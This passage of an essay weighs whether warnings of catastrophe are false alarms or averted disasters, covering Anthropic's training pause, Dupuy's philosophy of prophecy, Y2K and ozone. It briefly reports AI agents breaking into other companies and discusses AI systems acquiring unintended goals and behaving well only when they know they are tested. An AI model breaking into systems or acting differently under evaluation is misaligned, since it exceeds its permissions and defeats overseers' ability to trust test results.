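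The pretraining delay may still be worth more than three days if it sets a precedent. Amodei hopes that competitors will copy Anthropic's safety practices, which he calls a "Race to the Top". When new employees say they chose Anthropic because of some responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He says those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice soon afterward. Amodei also reports that after Anthropic promised in September to give outside evaluators the same sort of access as employees, a White House accord on superintelligence advocated similar steps across the industry. The accord shows that the idea had support, but it doesn't establish that Anthropic's example produced that support.

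OpenAI had already paused training in July, but only after its agents broke into other companies. Anthropic has shown that a leading company can delay training without being forced to by an incident and without a matching commitment from its rivals. This is evidence against the claim that competition makes any voluntary slowdown impossible. Lifland also thinks the 14-day wait is useful practice, since a company that had tried it could presumably apply a longer one more easily.

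A small chance of setting a precedent could matter as much as the delay itself. In his November essay, Amodei proposed a law requiring companies to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to improve its successors. Lifland projects that this law would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, on generous assumptions about how widely it would apply. If Anthropic's example made such a law 5 percentage points more likely, that would increase the expected delay by about three days.

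Precedents can also do harm. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) argues that Anthropic encourages rivals to race towards superintelligence as well as to copy its safety practices, and that those practices are still "woefully inadequate". If legislators decide that a six-week delay is responsible enough, they may not ask for a longer one. One commenter on the announcement suspected that Anthropic had simply reached a natural break between training runs. Another replied that someone inside the company would probably expose a fake pause.

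## Predicting doom in order to prevent it

In the Bible, God sends Jonah to tell the people of Nineveh that their city will fall in 40 days because of their wickedness. After Jonah delivers the message, the people fast and dress in sackcloth, and God spares them, so the prophecy prevents the disaster it predicted.

Hans Jonas, a German philosopher who wrote about responsibility for the future, thought it unjust to mock alarmists when things turn out well, because "to have been wrong may have been their merit". The French philosopher Jean-Pierre Dupuy takes up this defence in *Enlightened Doomsaying and the Concern for the Future*. More strangely, he also proposes that people should treat a catastrophe as fated so that they will prevent it.

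He illustrates it with a parable by another German philosopher, Günther Anders. Noah is tired of announcing a flood that nobody takes seriously, so he puts on sackcloth and ashes, which only mourners may wear. A crowd asks who has died. Noah tells them that they have. They ask when they died, and he says "Tomorrow". He is mourning them now because nobody will be left to do it after the flood. That evening a carpenter comes to his workshop and offers to help build an ark, "so that it may become false".

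The ark can't stop the rain. It can only falsify the prediction that everyone will drown.

### Why treat a catastrophe as fated?

Dupuy bases his argument on the observation that people can know about a danger without believing in it. Scientists had publicized the dangers of global warming for more than 25 years, he writes, but they were "crying out in the wilderness". He also cites Primo Levi, who tried to explain why many European Jews refused to believe in the extermination camps even on the railway platform at Auschwitz. Levi quoted an old German saying that things "whose existence is not morally possible cannot exist".

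*Living with Uncertainty* (Dupuy and Grinbaum, 2005) cites a related idea from the researcher David Fleming, who thought that a community recognizes a risk only to the extent that it thinks solutions exist. If Fleming was right, telling people that nobody can control AI might also make them doubt that it is dangerous.

The next premise is that people will believe in a catastrophe only if it seems to be part of a fixed future. Most of us picture time as a tree, in which each decision is a fork and none of the branches ahead is real yet. Dupuy calls this "occurring time". According to *Diabolical Diagramming* (2022), an article on his philosophy, he thinks this picture is dangerous because some branches always avoid the catastrophe, and people feel free to assume they are on one of them.

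He therefore concludes that a prophet should present the catastrophe as fated, and he explains this with another picture of time, "projected time", in which the future is as fixed as the past. The two form a loop, because people react to the future they expect and so bring it about. Dupuy and Grinbaum think we already live this way much of the time. Experts announce tomorrow's traffic or next year's inflation as if it were already settled, although everyone knows that drivers and shoppers will produce it. A prophet in this sense looks for a fixed point, as Grunberg and Modigliani's forecaster did.

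Projected time also reverses the usual "what if". We normally think that if we acted differently today, tomorrow would be different. In projected time, tomorrow stays the same whatever we do, and if it were different, the past would have had to be different too. *Diabolical Diagramming* gives the example of someone writing in Ankara. If the writer were in New York now, they could not have been in Ankara a second ago, even though being in Ankara now didn't cause them to be there a second ago.

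### A fate that is also an accident

An obvious problem is that a fated event gives nobody a reason to act. If everyone will drown tomorrow whatever they do, the carpenter has no reason to leave home. And if people do prevent the catastrophe, it was never part of the future, so they were frightened into acting by something that did not exist. Dupuy compares this to stories in which a judge kills people destined to commit crimes, so they never commit them.

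Dupuy's solution relies on how people ordinarily think about tragedy. After a fatal accident, the family may feel that it was bound to happen, though nobody considered it inevitable the day before. For Dupuy, an event becomes necessary by happening, so a catastrophe can be necessary in retrospect even though it was accidental beforehand. Oedipus kills his father in a chance encounter at a crossroads, and afterwards the killing looks like destiny. Dupuy wants us to imagine ourselves after the catastrophe, when it will seem to have been inevitable, while remembering that it isn't inevitable until it occurs.

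Dupuy and Grinbaum advise people to keep in view a future catastrophic enough to repel them and credible enough to make them block it. The catastrophe must keep a "vanishing, but non-zero weight" in that future, and they say this weight is not a probability. Their example is Sir John Stevens, then head of London's police, who said in 2004 that some terrorist attack would inevitably get through and that his job was to make sure it didn't.

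*Diabolical Diagramming* explains how Dupuy tries to make this consistent. Suppose a prophet says in 2030, "By 2050, the catastrophe will necessarily have happened." In Dupuy's scheme, the truth of the statement depends on when someone makes it. It is true in 2030, but false from 2050 on if no catastrophe has happened by then. This avoids a contradiction, but it means that a prophecy can be true when the prophet makes it even though the event never happens. Most people would find it simpler to say that the prophecy was false, or that it was a warning.

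The article also describes a simplified version, in which the catastrophe is certain to come eventually but people can keep postponing it. This gives them a clear reason to act, since a century's delay is worth having. But Dupuy rejects treating the catastrophe itself as fixed, partly because people who believe it will come anyway might do nothing.

### Would an ordinary warning do as well?

Noah could have said, "Everyone without an ark will drown." That would have given the carpenter the same reason to help without requiring a new theory of time. Dupuy agrees that such a warning makes sense and can be correct even if the catastrophe never comes, but he objects that such warnings don't move people enough.

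That is a claim about psychology, and Dupuy supports it with history and parables rather than experiments. People have done less about climate change than scientists urged, but this may be because action is expensive and powerful companies oppose it. A prophet would face the same opposition. *Diabolical Diagramming* points out that Dupuy's method requires people, including those who profit from the present course, to coordinate around a shared picture of the future. It also mentions the political scientist Benoît Pelopidas's worry that people who see how hard the method is to apply may do nothing but hope for good luck.

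Some psychological evidence does favour Dupuy. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman found that people are disproportionately averse to losses that are certain rather than probable, an effect that Dupuy and Grinbaum mention but don't pursue. In such experiments, however, participants can avoid the certain loss by choosing another option. That resembles "we will certainly die if we build this" more than "we will certainly die", so a conditional warning can use the same effect.

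Dupuy's method also seems to need listeners who take the danger seriously but don't fully believe the prophecy, since someone certain of the flood would have no reason to build an ark. The carpenter wants to make the prophecy false, so he must think that is possible. In the biblical story, Jonah gives no condition under which Nineveh would be spared, but its king orders a fast because he thinks God might still relent.

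It is hard to say whether the method is honest. According to *Diabolical Diagramming*, Dupuy requires a theory of time to be consistent and "not true, but useful". He cites the mathematician Henri Poincaré, who thought that scientists could choose a geometry for its convenience. But physicists can tell each other that they have done this, while a prophet who tells a frightened crowd that its death is certain, and privately regards this as a useful way of speaking, is misleading the crowd.

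The method is honest if everyone involved understands it. Project teams sometimes imagine that their project has already failed and work out why, and nobody feels deceived. Dupuy published his reasoning, so he may have something like this in mind. But he wanted people to be afraid, and this exercise is probably less frightening than Noah in sackcloth.

Someone who sincerely declares that control has been lost can use the same words as Dupuy's prophet but want something different from listeners. The prophet wants the carpenter to come and help. Someone who sincerely thinks that nothing can prevent catastrophe must think the carpenter's work is futile, unless it has some other value, such as Yudkowsky's "dignity". Dupuy and Grinbaum warn that people become paralysed when the future looks "irreparably catastrophic". By that standard, a declaration that nobody can save us from AI is bad doomsaying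 if people fully believe it.

Jonas's defence doesn't fit the sincere speaker very well either. If people respond to the declaration by preventing the catastrophe, the speaker was wrong that it was unstoppable, which is the claim that distinguished the declaration from a warning. The speaker might deserve thanks for the result, but didn't predict it or try to bring it about.

Dupuy developed these ideas mainly for climate change and nuclear war. His closest approach to AI may be his paper with Grinbaum on nanotechnology, which begins with the mathematician John von Neumann's work on self-reproducing machines. Von Neumann expected that the builders of sufficiently complex machines would one day feel as helpless before them as we do before complex natural phenomena. Dupuy and Grinbaum predicted that engineers would come to measure success by how much their creations surprised them. They expected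 engineers to give up control "by design" rather than by mistake as a result, but did not conclude that control was already lost. They wanted scientists and the public to keep reassessing where the technology was heading, because no single forecast would stay valid for long.

### The year-2000 bug

Jonas wrote that the alarmists may deserve credit for being wrong, but they may also simply have been mistaken. Telling an averted catastrophe from a false alarm requires asking, as Biggs does, what would have happened if people had believed something else.

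The Y2K bug is a good test because some countries prepared much more than others. Early programmers had saved memory by storing only the last two digits of each year, so a computer might mistake 2000 for 1900. Experts predicted widespread failures on 1 January 2000, and some people expected the end of civilization. *Y2K Aftermath* (2000), by the US Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem, puts American spending at about $100 billion and cites an estimate of $500 billion worldwide. Hundreds of computer problems followed, including late Medicare payments and a degraded spy satellite system, but none caused serious disruption.

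Quiggin (2004), in *The Y2K scare*, argues that most of the money was wasted. He is an Australian economist who had said much the same in newspaper columns before the date arrived. His main evidence is that countries that did little fared about as well as the others:

| Country | Preparation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| United States | About $100 billion, or $360 per person | No major problems |
| Australia | About A$12 billion, or A$630 per person | No major problems |
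| Italy | Less per person than the US; the official Y2K body first met in February 1999 | No major problems |
| Russia | Less per person than the US | No major problems |

People who believe that the work averted a disaster have several replies. The CFO's *Y2K aftermath* (2000) argues that developing countries, Russia and eastern Europe depended less on technology and were more used to coping when it failed. The Conversation adds that software companies released their repairs worldwide, so the work also protected those who hadn't prepared. The Senate committee thought that some countries had also done a lot of work in the last two months of 1999, using methods developed elsewhere, and that multinational companies had fixed systems wherever they operated.

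Quiggin finds it absurd that Italy had too few computers to be at risk. He also thinks that countries with older machines should have suffered more, because old software caused the problem. If late starters could borrow other countries' solutions, he asks, why didn't Australia do the same? That is a fair question about Australia, but someone had to write the repairs before others could borrow them.

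The spending figures are too rough to settle the matter. According to the Senate committee, the United States had a quarter of the world's computer assets. If it spent $100 billion of the $500 billion spent worldwide, it spent about 25% less per computer than the rest of the world. But the committee also cites an estimate by the research company IDC of $134 billion out of $320 billion, which would mean the United States spent more than twice as much per computer as the rest of the world.

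Comparisons within a country avoid some of these difficulties. The United States had more than 23 million small businesses, and surveys had shown that many weren't ready, yet few reported failures. The government explained that firms had quickly fixed any problems without telling anyone. As Quiggin observes, this implies that waiting for something to break and then repairing it had worked.

Some evidence was also available before 1 January 2000. The consultancy Gartner had estimated that 35% of failures would occur during 1999 and 65% on or after that date, partly because many organizations' financial year 2000 began in 1999. People should therefore have expected nearly twice as many failures in 2000 as in 1999. Reportedly, no critical system failed in 1999, even though some organizations had prepared poorly, and Quiggin concludes that the best estimate for 2000 was zero. This is slightly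 too confident. If critical failures were independent and the true average for 1999 was three, there would still have been a 5% chance of seeing none, and Gartner's proportions would then imply five or six in 2000, too few to end civilization.

Tests of the chips inside lifts, power stations and other equipment supported the same conclusion. In late 1998 and early 1999, experts projected that 2–3% of the chips would fail. By the end of 1999, the predicted rate had fallen to 0.001%.

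The predictions of collapse therefore look like a false alarm. The bug was real, though. More than 70% of companies in surveys had found Y2K faults before the new year, and even Quiggin would have repaired a few critical systems in advance. It is less clear how much money people wasted. Barton reported in the *New Zealand Herald* that IDC estimated the world had overspent by $70 billion, about 22% of IDC's estimate of total spending. The head of New Zealand's Y2K commission replied that IDC had based its estimate on countries such as Bulgaria and Vietnam, which depended much less on computers.

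A decision can be reasonable even if it turns out to have been unnecessary. Dupuy and Grinbaum give the example of an urn in which two-thirds of the balls are black. Betting on black is right even if the next ball is white. They think catastrophes call for a different kind of judgment, just as our judgment of a drunk driver depends on whether a child happened to be in the road. The Senate committee defended the Y2K spending by citing the evidence from 1998 and early 1999, when the threat looked serious. Quiggin thinks the evidence against the threat was decisive by the middle of 1999. Both could be right, in which case it was sensible to begin the work but wasteful to continue it at the same pace.

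### The ozone layer

In the 1970s and 1980s, scientists warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), chemicals used in refrigerators and spray cans, were destroying the ozone that shields the Earth from ultraviolet light. Governments agreed to restrict CFCs in the 1987 Montreal Protocol. The predicted surge in skin cancer did not happen. In Marginal Revolution's *The Prophet's Paradox* (2025), the economist Alex Tabarrok describes a critic who cited the ozone warnings as an example of exaggeration, and answers that the treaty is one reason the disaster didn't happen.

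All countries share one atmosphere, so scientists estimate the treaty's effect by simulating a world without it on computers, rather than by comparing countries. In 2009 Paul Newman of NASA and colleagues published a simulation in which production of ozone-destroying chemicals kept growing by 3% a year. The simulated world had lost 17% of its ozone by 2020 and 67% by 2065, compared with 1980. In the real world, the amount of ozone-destroying chlorine in the atmosphere peaked in the 1990s and then declined.

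The simulation relies on chemistry that scientists can test in laboratories and in the atmosphere. It also assumes that CFC production would have grown 3% a year without a treaty, which is much less certain. At that rate production doubles about every 23 years, and companies or governments might have cut back on their own. The United States had already banned most CFC spray cans in 1978. The treaty may therefore deserve less credit than the simulation suggests, but that doesn't make the warnings a false alarm, because they also led to the 1978 ban.

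The ozone warnings had much better evidence behind them than the Y2K predictions did. Quiggin recalls in *An echo of Y2K* (Crooked Timber, 2009) that the big decisions about Y2K rested on anecdotes and on reports from consultants with "an obvious axe to grind", and he contrasts this with the vast scientific literature on climate change. The same contrast holds for ozone. Someone comparing the evidence in 1987 and in 1999 could have told the two cases apart before knowing how either would end.

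### Why prevention earns so little credit

Tabarrok's "prophet's paradox" is that "the more the prophet is believed beforehand, the less they are credited afterward". Few people would thank a ship's captain for steering around an iceberg, though they would blame one for hitting it. Marginal Revolution suggests that politicians therefore gain more from dealing with emergencies than from avoiding them. Britain's official inquiry into COVID-19 found that the government's pandemic planning had concentrated on coping with the disease rather than stopping its spread.

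This can happen even if voters aren't foolish. Suppose a disaster would cost $200 billion and has a 20% chance of occurring, and a $10 billion programme would cut the chance to 5%. The programme is a bargain because it saves $30 billion on average. With the programme, no disaster occurs in 95 cases out of 100, but in 80 of those 95 none would have occurred anyway. A voter who sees no disaster and says "we would have been fine without it" is right about 84% of the time, but would be wrong to conclude that the programme wasn't worth buying.

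Successful prevention can also remove the evidence that it was needed. An article in The Conversation about the coronavirus argues that the better people contain a pandemic, the less they will learn from it.

Y2K shows that incentives can also push officials to do too much. A manager who spent heavily on repairs could credit them for the quiet new year, while one who waited risked blame, and perhaps a lawsuit, for any computer failure. Quiggin thinks this is why so few people argued for doing less. Inaction was easy to punish because the bug had a fixed date, a cause a jury could understand, and a complete though expensive cure. AI catastrophe has no agreed date or cure, so a politician who neglects it faces less of this pressure.

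Later inquiries could correct both errors, but governments have little interest in them. Australia's 17-page report on its Y2K programme did not weigh costs against benefits. Slate wrote in 2009 that no government, private or academic body had examined Y2K since the US Senate committee, whose final report avoided looking deeply into whether the money was well spent.

### Can anyone test a prediction of extinction?

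If AI kills everyone, nobody will be left to confirm that a prediction of extinction was right, so anyone who checks one will find that humanity has survived so far. They would find this whether the past risk of extinction had been tiny or large. A list of failed extinction predictions is therefore weaker evidence of safety than it seems. This reasoning doesn't apply to lesser disasters, such as the worldwide famines that some writers predicted for the 1970s, because those would have left many witnesses.

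In Palladium's *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse*, Ben Landau-Taylor argues that careful prophets of doom describe only possibilities and models, so nobody can publicly prove them wrong. In his account, journalists and activists then drop the caveats, the public waits 20 or 30 years for the apocalypse and loses interest, and nobody ever admits that it isn't coming. His examples include Yudkowsky, who makes a point of not giving dates for superhuman AI, and *AI 2027*, which responded to criticism by stressing that 2027 was only the most likely year.

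The accusation is partly right. A prediction with no date can't fail by any particular date, and people who make one should expect less trust. But *AI 2027* is a poor example of this, because its writers gave median dates between 2028 and 2032 for artificial general intelligence. Those estimates will look bad if it hasn't been developed by 2040.

Palladium's list of scares also includes smog, acid rain and damage to the ozone layer, which Landau-Taylor says industry has mostly solved. He adds that most wealthy countries required companies to install cleaner technology. Those problems shrank because people acted on them, so they aren't evidence that the warnings were baseless.

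Another of Landau-Taylor's examples, nuclear winter, shows how a prediction of doom can be tested before the doom happens. Some scientists had predicted that a nuclear war would send soot high into the atmosphere, where it would block sunlight for years and cause mass starvation. Smoke from the huge oil fires of the 1991 Gulf War did not rise as high as predicted. Smoke from Canadian wildfires in 2017 did rise that high, but it cleared much faster than the models had implied. Landau-Taylor counts both as evidence against nuclear winter. Even if neither is decisive, the prediction is falsifiable, because observations like these can count against it.

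AI forecasters can offer similar tests. The danger claim implies that training will keep producing systems with goals their developers didn't intend, and that control methods that work on weak systems will tend to fail on stronger ones. If companies release far more capable systems with few precautions and these problems fade anyway, the warning will look like a false alarm. If the problems grow, then shrink only where companies adopt a particular control method, it will look as if that method averted a catastrophe. Forecasters would be more convincing if they wrote down beforehand which results would change their minds. Good behaviour in a laboratory wouldn't be enough evidence that the problems had shrunk, since a system might behave well only because it knows it is being tested.

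Either a false alarm or an averted catastrophe would refute a declaration that control has been lost. The difference still matters because people can relax after a false alarm but need to keep up their precautions after averting a catastrophe. Nobody needs to keep checking for the year-2000 bug, but governments that decided the ozone warnings had been exaggerated and allowed CFCs again would bring back the problem they had solved.
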